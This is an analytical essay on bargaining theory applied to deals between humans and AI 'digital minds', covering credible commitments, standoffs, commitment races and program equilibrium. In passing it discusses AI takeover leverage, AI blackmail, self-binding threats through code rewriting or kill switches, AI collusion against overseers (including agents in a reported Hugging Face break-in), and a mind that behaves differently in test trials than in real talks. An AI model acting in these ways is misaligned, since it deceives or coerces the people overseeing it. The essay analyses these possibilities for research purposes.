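AIs can't sue, so several proposals rely on someone who can. Redwood Research suggests a foundation whose trustees would represent the interests of AIs that had made deals. A developer would donate money earmarked for a particular AI, and the foundation would hold most of it until humans had better tools for judging whether the AI had kept its side of the deal. The AI would then have to trust the trustees more than it trusted the developer. The law doesn't yet provide for duties to an AI, so the arrangement would depend heavily on choosing trustees who cared about the job.

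*Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs* (Nardo, 2025) relies on ordinary contracts between humans, an idea that came out of a conversation with the law professor Gabriel Weil. The AIs would name people they trust. Each person would sign a contract with the developer, agreeing to recommend publicly that AIs work for it, and the developer would agree to pay that person if the AIs behaved well and would spend the money acceptably. The recommendation matters because a contract normally requires both sides to owe something. Each person would separately promise the AIs to spend the money as they asked. No court would enforce the promise to the AIs, but if the developer refused to pay, the person could sue like any other creditor.

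One reader of the proposal objected that a developer could show an AI a forged contract. Nardo accepted this for AIs that communicate only through filtered text, but thought that those with wide access to the internet would be harder to fool, since faking a video call takes more work than faking an email. However, wide access also makes an AI harder for humans to monitor. Another reader feared that reliable ways to pay AIs would make it easier for them to blackmail people. Schelling had noticed the same danger in the power to make promises. A secret ballot stops a voter from proving how he voted, so nobody can buy his vote or usefully threaten him over it. A human limit would complement human promises by capping what a blackmailer could extract, provided the limit held under threats.

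Salib and Goldstein propose legal rights that would let AIs hold property and enforce contracts themselves. Their general case rests on the gains from repeated trade, but the same rights would also make individual human promises easier to believe. Just as lenders trust a firm more if they can sue it, AIs might cooperate more readily with humans they could take to court. The law already gives such rights to corporations, which aren't conscious. Salib told Transformer that an AI with no cooperative way to pursue its goals is left only with uncooperative ones. Alexa Pan, who studies deals with AIs at Redwood Research, thinks that such rights would make long-term deals more enforceable but that humans and AIs could make some deals without them.

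Nardo doubts that they are desirable or feasible, and suspects that AIs would not expect human judges to rule against humans when the stakes were high. This problem is worst for the largest bargains. A court might well order a company to pay an AI $10,000, but it is much harder to imagine a court ordering a government to hand 45% of a country's energy to digital minds, or the government obeying. Nardo's scheme has a similar limit, since a trusted friend with a contract can win damages but can't deliver a power supply. In the discussion that followed, Nardo came to think that credibility would come mostly from particular people's habit of keeping promises, and less from legal mechanisms.

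Promises of compensation face the same obstacle. The discussion of *Being honest with AIs* considers AIs that gave up an 80% chance of taking over the world. A company probably couldn't give them anything close to 80% of all future resources in return. AIs are more likely to believe humans who promise what they already control.

### Starting with deals that humans can complete

Humans could earn some of this trust through deals small enough to complete at once. Transformer describes one such deal. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and Kyle Fish of Anthropic gave Claude 3 Opus, a model from 2024, the chance to object to tasks it didn't want to do, instead of misleading the experimenters. In some versions they also offered to donate up to $4,000 to causes of its choice. The model took the deal more than 75% of the time, and the researchers paid out the $4,000. But offering money changed its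 behaviour no more than offering to take its objections to Fish, who works on the welfare of Anthropic's models. So the experiment is better evidence that humans can keep their word than that payment persuades an AI.

Schelling recommended "practice" bargains over minor matters before a major one, so that each side could see that the other understood the value of trust. He also suggested dividing the major bargain into smaller steps. If two donors each agree to give the Red Cross a million dollars if the other does too, whoever pays first may be left paying alone. If they take turns giving small amounts, neither risks more than one instalment.

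In the energy example, delivering the energy in instalments could greatly reduce how much digital minds need to trust humans. If humans who broke their word could leave digital minds with nothing, digital minds would accept a limit of 55 only if they thought the chance of delivery was above 89%. If humans instead delivered the energy monthly, and digital minds could return to their alternatives at the first missed delivery, having lost only 2 of the 40 units those alternatives would give them, they would accept the same limit if they thought the chance was above 29%. This works only if digital minds keep their alternatives while the agreement runs. If humans also required them to dismantle their own power stations on the first day, a broken promise could again leave them with nothing.

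## The risk that both sides bind themselves

Digital minds could bind themselves too. Suppose humans commit to accepting no less than 60 of the 100 units of energy, and in the same week digital minds commit to accepting no less than 80. The demands add up to 140, and neither side can give way. Humans end up with 20 units, digital minds with 40, and the other 40 go to waste. This is a standoff, an impasse caused by both sides binding themselves to incompatible demands.

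Schelling explained the danger by imagining a society in which everyone treats the words "cross my heart" as absolutely binding. If people there know each other's true limits and bargain face to face, whoever first makes an offer with those words wins. If they bargain by letter, the oath takes effect when the writer signs, but the other party learns of it only when the letter arrives. A buyer might swear to pay no more than $16,000 while the seller's letter, swearing to accept no less than $19,000, is already in the post. The sale then fails, although any price between those figures would have suited both.

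Even modest demands can be incompatible. If humans committed to 45 units and digital minds to the 60 that an even split would give them, the two sides would be only 5 units apart but would still lose all 40. Any delay between one side's commitment and the other side's learning of it can cause this problem, not just slow post. For example, it could happen if two bodies voted on the same day.

Anyone about to sign a commitment has to consider that the other party may already have signed one, and Schelling expected this risk to discourage some people from committing at all. But the risk also gives an advantage to a bargainer who is known to be unreachable. The other side can't deter such a bargainer with a letter announcing its own commitment, so it knows that it can prevent a standoff only by not committing. A parliament in recess might have this advantage, as might a digital mind that had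 disconnected itself from outside messages.

Some commitment devices prevent one side from binding itself once the other has. Schelling's half-serious example is a driver who is fully and visibly insured against every kind of accident. Other drivers have to yield to him, and they can't respond in kind because no company will insure them once he is covered. Statutes and public pledges lack this safeguard, because one side's commitment doesn't stop the other from making its own.

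### Why unreliable commitments can be more dangerous

Two sides can bind themselves to incompatible demands through bad luck, as when their letters cross. Crawford (1982), in *A Theory of Disagreement in Bargaining*, asked whether two rational parties would knowingly run that risk. In his model, both sides decide at the same time whether to commit to a demand and how much to demand. If the demands are incompatible, each side learns what it would lose by backing down, but not what the other would lose. Each then chooses whether to hold firm or accept the other's offer. If both hold firm, they lose the surplus.

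Uncertainty about revocation costs matters because each side hopes to be stuck while the other can still back down. *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment* (Dutta, 2011) simplifies the model so that each side's revocation cost turns out to be either zero or too high for it to back down. If the two are equally likely, there is an equilibrium in which each side demands 30 of the 40 surplus units. A quarter of the time, neither side can back down and both get nothing. Half the time, only one side can back down, and it accepts 10 units, leaving 30 for the other. In the remaining quarter, both back down and get 20 each. On average, each side gains 15 units, 5 fewer than an even split at the start would have given it.

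Crawford found that more reliable commitments can make standoffs easier to avoid. When revocation costs are likely to be high, there are usually equilibria in which the parties make compatible demands and never disagree, but when high costs are unlikely enough, every equilibrium carries some risk of impasse. In Dutta's version of the model, every equilibrium carries that risk whenever the chance of a high cost is below one half.

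To see why, suppose both sides have bound themselves to an even split of a 40-unit surplus, and digital minds consider demanding all of it instead, with a commitment that is certain to hold. If the human commitment also holds, digital minds gain nothing instead of 20 units. If the human commitment fails, they gain 40. The demand is worth making when the human commitment is more likely to fail than to hold.

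A modest human limit can therefore provoke an aggressive reply if digital minds expect humans to abandon it. If humans would probably hold to a limit of 40 units, digital minds have good reason to settle for the remaining 60, but if humans would probably give way, digital minds do better to demand 80 and wait.

### The temptation to claim everything

Later work found that a small fee for making commitments can make standoffs much more likely. Ellingsen and Miettinen (2007), in *Disagreement and Authority*, studied two negotiators who could each bind themselves irrevocably for such a fee. In 2008 the same two economists published results for a model in which each attempt to commit succeeds independently with probability *q*, which is less than 1, and a side whose attempt fails has to bargain as if it had never tried. If the players repeatedly rule out strategies that are worse than an alternative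 whatever the other side does, only one outcome remains. Both sides try to claim the whole surplus, and conflict follows whenever both attempts succeed, which happens with probability *q*².

In the energy example, suppose *q* is one half and the two sides split the 40 surplus units evenly if neither commitment binds. The table shows each side's average gain over no deal, before subtracting the fee. Each cell lists the humans' gain first.

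| | Digital minds stay flexible | Digital minds try to commit |
|---|---|---|
| Humans stay flexible | 20 / 20 | 10 / 30 |
| Humans try to commit | 30 / 10 | 15 / 15 |

If only humans try to bind themselves, they have an even chance of getting all 40 units and otherwise split them equally with digital minds. Humans then average 30 units and digital minds average 10. If both sides try, there are four equally likely results: humans get everything, digital minds get everything, they split the surplus equally, or they lose it. Each side then averages 15 units, so a quarter of the surplus is lost on average.

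This is a prisoner's dilemma. If digital minds stay flexible, humans gain 30 units by trying to commit and 20 by staying flexible. If digital minds try to commit, humans gain 15 by trying too and only 10 by staying flexible. The same reasoning applies to digital minds, so both sides try, and both end up worse off than if neither had. Counting what they would have had anyway, humans get 35 units instead of 40, and they would get only 30 if they alone stopped trying.

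Moderate claims don't last in this model because committing carries a fee. Suppose both sides planned to commit to half the surplus. Humans could then skip the commitment, save the fee and still get their half, since digital minds would be claiming only the other half. But once digital minds expected humans to stay flexible, they would do better to claim everything. Compatible claims can last in Crawford's model, where committing is free.

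The result also depends on when the parties can commit. *Commitment in Alternating Offers Bargaining* explains that attempts by both sides to bind themselves may be unavoidable if they can commit only before the talks begin and can't be certain of success. Humans would face a different choice if they could wait to see whether the digital minds' attempt had worked.

### When commitments never fail

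Perfectly reliable commitments remove one of the reasons for answering a commitment with another. When a rival is trying to commit, a side gains from trying too only because the rival might fail. In the energy example, trying is worth 5 extra units when attempts succeed half the time, 1.8 when they succeed 90% of the time, and nothing when they always succeed. If the other side is certain to commit, even a small fee makes it better to stay flexible.

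If a commitment is certain to succeed, there are three possible outcomes instead of one. In two of them, one side commits and takes the whole surplus while the other stays flexible. In the third, each side commits at random, often enough to leave the other indifferent between committing and not. Suppose the surplus is 40 units, a side gives up 1 unit to commit, and each side must either claim the whole surplus or stay flexible. In the third outcome, each side will then commit 95% of the time, and about 90% of negotiations will end in a standoff. Each side will gain an average of 1 unit.

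Ellingsen and Miettinen concluded that when commitments are irrevocable, the only alternative to damaging conflict is a very unequal relationship of authority, in which one party always gives way. Humans would not welcome that choice, since they might be the party that gives way. In Chlaß and Miettinen's laboratory experiment, however, students mostly agreed on roughly equal shares even when both players could make irrevocable commitments.

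Politicians who make public promises can fall into a similar trap. *Prenegotiation Public Commitment in Domestic and International Bargaining* (Leventoğlu and Tarar, 2005) models negotiators who lose support at home if they settle for less than they have publicly demanded. One negotiator can gain from making such a demand. But if both would lose a similar amount of support by breaking their word, both make high demands that no agreement can satisfy, even though they would be better off if neither spoke publicly. Leventoğlu and Tarar see this as a reason for secret talks. Schelling had likewise noted that two parties who fear a stalemate may agree to negotiate in private.

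### Waiting for the other side to weaken

So far, a standoff has meant losing the surplus for good. In practice, the parties could keep talking until one of the commitments gave way. Ellingsen and Miettinen's second model, from 2014, allows for this. Each negotiator can make a lasting commitment to an offer, but it may decay at any time, after which the negotiator can make a new one. Both sides begin with incompatible commitments and agree once one commitment decays. The result is a war of attrition, in which each side tries to outlast the other.

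The loss depends on how long the commitments last. If each side's commitment had a 10% chance of decaying in any month, the first would decay after a little over five months on average. If the 40 units of surplus are what a deal would save each year, the two sides would lose about 18 units while they waited. With a 1% chance each month, the average wait would be just over four years and the loss about 167 units.

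Commitments that decay faster also lead to more equal terms, while negotiators who are more patient, more firmly committed or less worried about risk can expect a larger share. Each side therefore has a reason to make its commitment last longer than the other's, even though both would lose less if their commitments decayed quickly.

Miettinen and Vanberg (2024), in *Commitment and Conflict in Unanimity Bargaining*, give an example of how a commitment might decay. A country enters climate talks committed to the principle that each nation's efforts should be proportional to its net emissions per person. Before the talks open, new evidence shows that its emissions are higher than it thought. Its negotiators can now accept a larger burden without breaking their word. A human limit based on a principle could weaken in the same way, for instance if new measurements showed that humans needed less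 energy than they had claimed.

### When aggressive demands defeat themselves

Dutta's other results are more encouraging. In Ellingsen and Miettinen's model, whether a commitment holds does not depend on how much the parties demand. Dutta objects to this assumption and to the assumption that a party must concede if its commitment fails. It is easy to imagine a device that forces a negotiator to hold firm, but a negotiator who can back down with little penalty still has a choice, and does best to hold firm if the other side is about to concede.

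If conceding is a choice, large demands become less attractive because they give the other side less reason to concede. If humans demanded the whole surplus of 40 units, digital minds would gain nothing by conceding, so even a tiny revocation cost would make them hold to their own demand. If humans instead demanded 25 units, digital minds could gain 15 by conceding, and would prefer a standoff only if their revocation cost were above 15.

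Simple models miss this effect if they allow only two revocation costs, zero and one high enough to rule out backing down, because the size of the demand then makes little difference to who can retreat. Dutta allowed every cost in between and assumed that both sides learn the costs, almost exactly, after making their demands. If both sides face the same cost, no equilibrium ends in impasse. When one side asks for much more than the other, either the cost is so high that both hold firm, or the side that asked for more backs down, so neither side gains by asking for more. If the two sides' costs are independent, there is still no impasse as long as high costs are, roughly speaking, at least as likely as low ones.

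Dutta (2023), in *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment*, extended the analysis to talks that can last for any number of rounds. If the two sides make incompatible demands and neither concedes, they try again in a later round. As in the one-round model from Dutta's 2012 essays, a side that concedes takes a penalty that grows with the amount it gives up. In equilibrium, neither side makes a demand and then concedes, because it could have avoided the penalty by asking for less at the start. So in any round, either the two demands add up to exactly the total being divided or both sides refuse to concede.

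In Dutta's model, bargainers agree at once if they are "familiar", meaning that they won't follow a plan if they could both do better by switching to another. As concession costs become very high, only one division of the surplus remains possible, and it depends on how patient each side is and how their concession costs compare. Less familiar parties may take longer to agree, though the delay has an upper limit. In some of the equilibria with delay, the parties open with extreme demands and gradually soften them.

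Which model fits humans and digital minds depends on why their commitments might fail. If a government stayed in office and had to decide whether to bear the damage of breaking its pledge, Dutta's models would fit better. If an election replaced it with a government eager to settle on any terms, the commitment would fail for reasons unrelated to the size of the demand, as in Ellingsen and Miettinen's. Digital minds are therefore more likely to be tempted to claim everything when a limit depends on one government's survival.

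Dutta's results also depend on information that the two sides might lack. Crawford's negotiators never learn each other's revocation costs, and they can still reach an impasse. Digital minds might estimate quite well how much political damage humans would suffer by retreating, but humans may have no idea how much a digital mind would lose by abandoning a goal or rewriting its own instructions. The two sides would also hardly be familiar with each other, in Dutta's sense, at their first major negotiation, though smaller deals beforehand could make them more familiar.

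### Settlements that need many signatures

Humans and digital minds might each negotiate as several parties rather than one. A settlement could need the consent of dozens of governments, several AI developers and more than one group of digital minds, any of which could announce its own minimum. In Miettinen and Vanberg's model of negotiations among many parties, every party starts each round by declaring the least it will accept for its vote. Each declaration has the same fixed probability of binding its party for that round. A randomly chosen party then proposes a division, and everyone votes.

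If the agreement must be unanimous, there is always an equilibrium with wasteful delay. Each party demands so much that, if its commitment holds, a deal is possible only if everyone else's fails. With two parties, the chance of conflict is *q*², as before. With more parties, conflict is much more likely. If each commitment holds half the time, three parties have a 50% chance of reaching a deal in any round, while ten have a chance of about 1% and would need 93 rounds on average.

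A better equilibrium may also exist, in which the parties make modest demands that fit together. But a party whose commitment fails will accept a little less than its planned share, so another party can try to take the difference by demanding more from the start. This gamble becomes more attractive as the number of parties rises, because the chance that at least one commitment will fail rises too. If each commitment holds 90% of the time, a party in a group of three has a 19% chance that at least one of the others' commitments will fail. In a group of ten, the chance is 61%.

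Miettinen and Vanberg calculated how reliable commitments must be for an efficient equilibrium to exist. With *n* parties, each commitment must hold with a probability of at least

((*n* − 1)/(2*n* − 1))^(1/(*n* − 1))

| Parties whose consent is needed | Lowest reliability that allows an efficient equilibrium |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 5 | 82% |
| 10 | 92% |
| 27 | 97% |
| 193 | 99.6% |

The last two rows correspond to the membership of the European Union and the United Nations. Above these thresholds, the parties could still fall into the wasteful equilibrium. *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining* (Miettinen and Vanberg, 2023), an earlier version of the work, adds that unanimity does the most damage when the gaps between sessions are long.

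Real organisations have had similar trouble. The World Trade Organization missed a December 2002 deadline for changing its intellectual property rules because one member blocked a consensus. In 2022, Turkey's president publicly opposed Finland and Sweden's bids to join NATO, which expert observers saw as an attempt to win concessions from the United States and other members. These cases show how much influence a single holdout can have, but they don't confirm the model's explanation of why members hold out.

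In the model, dropping the unanimity rule solves the problem completely, even if all the parties but one must still agree. The proposer can then leave out the party that demands the most. Suppose two of three votes are enough, and the proposer faces two others who have both committed to the same high share. Either of them can guarantee a place in the deal by asking for slightly less, so they undercut each other until nobody gains from a commitment. Miettinen and Vanberg cite experimental evidence that groups do leave out the members who demand the most.

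But a settlement without delay can be very unfair. With ten patient parties and a rule that requires nine votes, the proposer in such a model would keep about a fifth of the surplus, give about a tenth to each of eight others, and leave the last party with nothing. Unanimity at least guarantees that nobody ends up worse off than without a deal. A majority rule that counted digital minds and humans together could let a coalition override the human limit.

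Majority voting also can't exclude a party that controls something digital minds can't get elsewhere. The competition that prevents delay could leave humans with a smaller share if human parties undercut one another, as Mohseni's identical groups do.

A settlement could limit these dangers by requiring unanimous consent only for a few essential protections, such as a minimum supply of energy for each country, and a large majority for everything else. Humans could also set their limit by majority vote before the talks, so that digital minds faced one human demand instead of dozens. Both sides would still have to consent, and the prisoner's dilemma between them would remain.

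### Signs that a standoff is forming

The simplest way to check whether the parties' commitments conflict is to add up the minimums they have announced. If humans say they need at least 55 units and digital minds say they need at least 60, the total is 115, which is more than there is to divide, and at least one side will have to retreat. Retreating may still be easy at that stage. Schelling observed that commitments often become firm gradually, through a series of actions, and that news of them may arrive through newspapers or hearsay. The time to check for a conflict is therefore after a minimum is first announced and before a vote makes it law.

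Changes in the demands are more informative than their starting level. Extreme opening demands that soften from one round to the next fit the gradual equilibria in Dutta's model. Demands that stay the same, or that negotiators begin to defend as matters of principle, are more worrying, because retreating later would mean giving up the principle as well as the units. Other bad signs are negotiators starting to speak mainly to their own supporters and officials assuming in their plans that the other side's commitment will fail. When both sides assume this, they take the gamble that leads to conflict in Ellingsen and Miettinen's model.

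Schelling warned that small disputes can become so closely tied to a large one that willingness to settle them looks like eagerness to settle everything. Humans and digital minds might first stop agreeing on routine matters, such as repairs to a shared power line, because neither side wants to seem weak. They would then lose the small successes that might have made the larger negotiation easier.

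None of these signs is conclusive. Schelling noted that an observer can seldom tell whether negotiators are using the tactic deliberately, by intuition or by accident. A speech that seems to bind a government may be ordinary politics, and a digital mind's silence may be due to a technical fault. But mistaking a real commitment for a bluff can do great harm, because a standoff is hard to undo even when both sides want to. Each way out leads to different terms, so the two sides can disagree about which to take, just as they disagreed about the energy.

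## Facing a counterpart that can bind itself better

Schelling imagined a society where people treat "cross my heart" as absolutely binding. He observed that if only some people did so, and everyone knew who they were, those people would have the advantage. When a buyer from this group swears to pay no more than $16,000, the offer is final. The buyer knows that a seller from outside the group who insists on $19,000 is only haggling.

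Digital minds might turn out to be able to bind themselves in ways that humans cannot, but intelligence alone would not give them this ability. Schelling noted that a sophisticated negotiator may find it hard to seem as obstinate as a truly obstinate one, and a digital mind known for finding loopholes would have the same trouble. To commit itself credibly, it would have to give up its freedom to concede in a way that humans could recognise.

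### How a digital mind might bind itself

Leskelä's *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios* surveys the methods advanced AIs might use to make commitments and finds serious weaknesses in all of them. The essay was published by the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works on preventing conflict between powerful AIs. It deals with AIs committing to one another and mostly leaves aside whether they could commit to humans, who would often find it harder to check those commitments.

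The most direct method is for a digital mind to rewrite itself so that it would refuse any share below 75 units of energy, but humans would have to find that change and understand it. Leskelä thinks that systems built by today's methods, which rely on training in large and complex environments, may be as opaque as human brains. Researchers still mostly can't explain the nervous system of the worm *C. elegans*, which has only 302 neurons. Early writers on AI safety often assumed instead that advanced systems would have tidy designs and code that others could read.

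Advanced AIs might later redesign themselves to be readable, because others would then trade with them more willingly. In that case, early systems would be bad at binding themselves, even if they were superhuman in other ways, and their successors would be good at it. But even a readable mind could have arranged an escape beforehand, for example by telling another system to undo the commitment after a month of impasse.

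A digital mind could also delegate the negotiation to a successor built for the purpose. Companies do something similar when they reward a manager for staying in a market rather than for making profits, since rivals then expect the manager to fight them even at a loss. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2026) describes a hypothetical case in which two AIs each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a resource before either can check what the other has done. Delegation gives leverage only if the other side believes that the original mind can't replace the delegate or change its instructions. A delegate as complex as the mind that made it is no easier to interpret. Leskelä suggests training a delegate openly for a single negotiation, so that observers can inspect the process. Humans could probably follow the training more easily than they could interpret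 a finished mind, but a more capable system would still have to carry out whatever the delegate agreed to.

Humans could check a commitment built into simple hardware without having to read a digital mind. For example, humans and digital minds might share a power station with a switch that shut it down if digital minds received less than 75 units, and engineers from both sides could inspect the switch. Such devices handle unexpected events badly. Leskelä mentions nuclear deterrence, where unusual weather has led to mistaken near-launches. They are also too crude to represent a complicated trade agreement, though they can carry out a destructive threat. The commitments that humans could check most easily might therefore be destructive threats, which they would least like to face.

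A group of AIs could pay for an arbitrating system, with far more computing power than any of them, to judge whether each meant what it said. If they built it together, each could be fairly confident that no other had rigged it. Humans who couldn't follow the work would have less reason to be confident. The system would also have to cost less than the gains from the deals it made possible, which in the energy example are 40 units.

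Humans have the most control over contracts. Salib and Goldstein want AIs to have legal rights so that humans and AIs can trade, but a digital mind with the right to make contracts could also copy Schelling's house buyer by promising a third party a ruinous sum if it ever accepted less than 75 units. Courts could refuse to enforce such a contract, and the law already makes some commitments unenforceable. Leskelä points out that a kidnapper could hardly hire a lawyer to draft an enforceable contract binding him to kill his hostages if nobody paid.

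A good reputation would be weak evidence of a firm commitment. An agent that plans for the very long term has reason to keep its word while the stakes are low, whatever it intends to do when they are high. If winning one contest would let it eliminate its rivals, it would have few later negotiations to worry about.

### Commitments that humans cannot see

Any of these methods might bind a digital mind without persuading humans to concede. Humans would face the same choice as digital minds that doubt a human limit. If digital minds announced that they had bound themselves to accept no less than 75 units, humans should settle for the remaining 25 only if they were more than 75% sure the announcement was true.

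By this test, a digital mind that nobody can read is outside Schelling's group, however firmly it has bound itself. Humans might belong to it instead for a while, because a digital mind could study their constitutions and measure their power lines, but they could make little sense of its code. If Leskelä's guess about readable successors is right, the humans' advantage would be temporary.

Schelling noted that a negotiator can benefit from not recognising how the other party commits itself, as long as the other party fully understands that the negotiator can't recognise it. A digital mind that knew humans could not recognise its commitments would also know that only its own restraint could prevent a standoff.

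Leskelä adds that checking a complex mind takes work from both sides, which favours cooperative commitments over threats. Humans would happily help verify a promise to deliver medicines, but they have no reason to help a digital mind prove that it can't make concessions. The digital mind might bind itself anyway, and humans would then discover the commitment when negotiations reached an impasse. Leskelä considers this unwise for the AI, but it would hurt humans too.

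Humans could also test the commitment without reading any code. If they had a copy of the digital mind, they could run the negotiation thousands of times and see whether it ever accepted less than 75 units. Consistent refusal would not prove that the commitment was real, because a mind that recognised the trials could refuse every time and then concede in the real talks. If the commitment was real, the trials would also help the digital mind by giving humans the confidence to accept its terms.

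### What unequal odds would do

If digital minds became better at binding themselves, humans could lose most of the surplus. In Ellingsen and Miettinen's model, two sides try to commit at once, and both attempts have the same chance of holding. The illustrative figures below extend their rules to unequal chances and do not come from their work. They assume that human attempts hold 30% of the time, that digital minds' attempts hold 90% of the time, and that each side claims the whole 40-unit surplus when it tries. If neither side is bound, they split the surplus evenly. The table shows average gains over no deal, with the humans' gain first.

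| | Digital minds stay flexible | Digital minds try to commit |
|---|---|---|
| Humans stay flexible | 20 / 20 | 2 / 38 |
| Humans try to commit | 26 / 14 | 2.6 / 26.6 |

When both sides try to commit, there is a 63% chance that only the digital minds' commitment holds and they take everything. Humans take everything 3% of the time, and the two sides split the surplus 7% of the time. In the remaining 27% of cases, both commitments hold and nobody gets anything, which wastes 10.8 units on average.

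Digital minds do better by trying to commit, whether or not humans also try. Humans gain only 0.6 units by trying as well, so a commitment that used up one unit to set up would leave them worse off. But their attempt would reduce the digital minds' share by 11.4 units, so both sides could gain from a trade. If digital minds guaranteed humans 5 units of the surplus in return for humans staying flexible, digital minds would get 35 units and humans 5, compared with 26.6 and 2.6 if both sides tried to commit. Humans would need to trust the guarantee, but both sides would want to make it easy to check.

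By these figures, humans would benefit more from weakening the digital minds' ability to commit than from improving their own. If humans raised their own chance of success from 30% to 90%, they would gain 3.8 units on average instead of 2.6, and nearly a third of the original 100 units would go to waste. If they instead lowered the digital minds' chance from 90% to 50%, they would gain 13. They might do this by refusing to enforce contracts that tie digital minds to a demand, or by refusing to run modified versions on human-owned machines. Ignoring the digital minds' commitments would not be enough, because a commitment that holds still causes an impasse even if no one notices it. Humans' power to take these steps would also shrink along with the rest of their leverage.

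### Programs that read each other

The two sides could avoid this waste if each made its commitment depend on the other's. Computer programs offer an unusually exact way to do so. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) describes games in which each player submits a program that can read the other player's before it acts. The programs are in program equilibrium, an idea Tennenholtz introduced in 2004, if neither player could do better by submitting a different one. In principle, a "program" could be a set of company bylaws or a national constitution, so humans could take part too.

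In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, where attempts to commit succeeded half the time, each side gained 15 units if both tried to commit and 20 if neither did. Both sides could submit the same program, which stays flexible if the other side's program is an exact copy of it and otherwise tries to commit. Each side would then gain 20 units, and a side that submitted any other program would gain at most 15.

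This would no longer work with the unequal odds. Digital minds can average at least 26.6 units by trying to commit, whatever humans do, so they would reject an arrangement that gave them 20. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) explains that conditional programs can sustain any feasible outcome that gives each player at least what it could secure alone. Here, such programs could save the 10.8 units that would otherwise be wasted, but humans might get anything from 2.6 to 13.4 units of the surplus. The theory doesn't determine the division, so the two sides would still have to bargain over which pair of programs to use.

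Programs that look for exact copies are also fragile, because one stray character makes two copies differ. A more robust program, called DupocBot ("defect unless proof of cooperation"), searches for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it, and cooperates only if it finds one. Earlier researchers showed that two DupocBots cooperate with each other if they can search for long enough proofs, even though each seems to need a proof that the other has already found its proof. Duclaux and colleagues specified the proof system precisely and had a computer check the mathematics.

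Reading a counterpart's code has been harder in practice. In a 2013 tournament described in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026), arbitrary programs played the prisoner's dilemma after receiving each other's code. Analysing the code proved so unreliable that the top finishers ignored it. Language models may be making it easier. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) reports that models playing such games wrote programs that parsed an opponent's code and adapted to it, although a short program is far easier to read than a digital mind.

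Duclaux and colleagues also studied partial transparency, in which each program receives only a belief about what the other program might be. In their prisoner's dilemma experiments, more transparency allowed more cooperation and also made cooperation more common when successful programs multiplied at the expense of others.

The worst case for humans would be if digital minds could read a human constitution but humans could not read digital minds. Humans could not then make their actions depend on which program digital minds had submitted, so digital minds would gain nothing by submitting a cooperative one. In the energy example, digital minds would try to commit, and humans who foresaw this would have no reason to refrain from trying too.

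Transparency among digital minds could hurt humans in another way. Duclaux and colleagues mainly worry about collusion, where AIs that should be checking each other cooperate against the people who deployed them. They cite reports on OpenAI agents involved in a 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Some of the agents apparently ended their own runs to get information for others. Digital minds that could bind themselves to one another might refuse to compete for human help, while human groups that can't do this undercut one another. The digital minds could gain that advantage even if humans couldn't verify anything.

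### Why conditional commitments may still clash

DiGiovanni's model of AI bargaining, published in June 2026, drops the assumption that both players submit their programs at the same time. Before bargaining, each of two AIs can bind itself to rules about how it will bargain. For example, an AI might demand everything if it could prove that the other would give in, and otherwise accept no less than half. Each can also open or close the channels through which it would learn of the other's commitments, or use the time to think and develop new abilities. Bargaining begins once each knows which program the other has chosen.

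An AI might close its communication channels if it wants to use a sophisticated program but can't yet commit to it. Before it can, the other AI might bind itself to a high demand in the hope of influencing it. If the first AI can't learn of the demand, the other loses that reason to make one. This is Schelling's advantage of being unreachable, and it has the same drawback, because the other AI may have closed its channels too.

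The model covers two AIs that can make fully credible commitments and have no private information. It leaves out the strategic choices of the humans who develop them. In negotiations with digital minds, humans would probably have private information and be unable to make fully credible commitments, so the model is a better guide to why a party would commit early than to who would win.

In a follow-up, *Taboo “equilibrium”*, DiGiovanni asks why AIs with such flexible commitments would ever clash. One could look at the other's program before choosing its own. But the other might expect this and add a clause that demands more from anyone who looks first, since looking suggests a readiness to adapt.

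Humans could face the same trap. Suppose the digital minds' program demands 75 units if humans inspect it before committing, which leaves the humans with 25. If they instead commit to demanding 40 without inspecting it, they will get 40 if the program's ordinary demand is 60 or less, and 20 if it is higher. Not inspecting is the better gamble if they think there is more than a 25% chance that the ordinary demand is 60 or less.

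An AI could instead promise to lower its demand whenever the two sides' demands clash, but the other side would then have a reason to raise its own. The two sides also cannot rely on thinking alike. Even if they share a general theory of rational choice, they may model the situation differently or start from different evidence, and a human parliament and a digital mind would have much less in common than two AIs would.

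DiGiovanni argues that these remedies can't guarantee agreement and that game theorists shouldn't assume each side will correctly predict the other, but does not conclude that conflict is inevitable. Past behaviour may not help much with prediction, because earlier dealings were probably less important and took place under different rules.

### The race to commit first

If whoever commits first can force the other to adapt, both have a reason to hurry. *The Commitment Races problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) named the resulting danger a commitment race, in which each side binds itself before it has thought or learned enough because it fears having to respond to the other's commitment. Kokotajlo argues that agents who look only at consequences, and ignore how a situation arose, will threaten anyone who seems likely to give in. They will also give in to credible threats themselves unless they have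 a reputation to protect.

Committing "first" here means committing before learning of the other's commitment, even if the other committed earlier. In one of Kokotajlo's examples, two AIs each resolve to punish anyone who bullies them, but they use different formulas to decide when a demand is too high. They meet many years later and end up in all-out war. Humans and digital minds could make the same mistake if humans swore to punish any demand for more than half the energy, and digital minds swore to punish any demand for more than half the surplus. Humans would consider a demand for 50 units fair, while digital minds would regard any demand above 40 as bullying.

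Kokotajlo argues that even advanced AIs might not see this coming, because the pressure to be early would push them to commit when they knew less than they later would. Threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people today, but an AI could make a devastating commitment by altering its own code, and might be harder to retaliate against. As a toddler, a friend of Kokotajlo's threatened to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, but luckily she had no way to bind herself to do it.

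Kokotajlo described these as strong claims "weakly held", and others dispute whether capable AIs would race at all. Much of the dispute concerns updateless agents, which follow whatever policy looked best before they learned anything about their situation. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he asks you for $100. If it lands tails, he gives you $1,000 if he predicts that you would have paid on heads. After seeing heads, you gain nothing by paying. But before the toss, a policy of paying is worth $450 on average, so an updateless agent still pays.

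Such an agent might be immune to bullying. It could choose a policy that made unfair demands unprofitable before hearing any demand, and keep to it when one came. It could then safely learn about the other side's commitments, because knowing them would not lead it to respond worse. On this view, two wise agents would have no reason to race to commit first.

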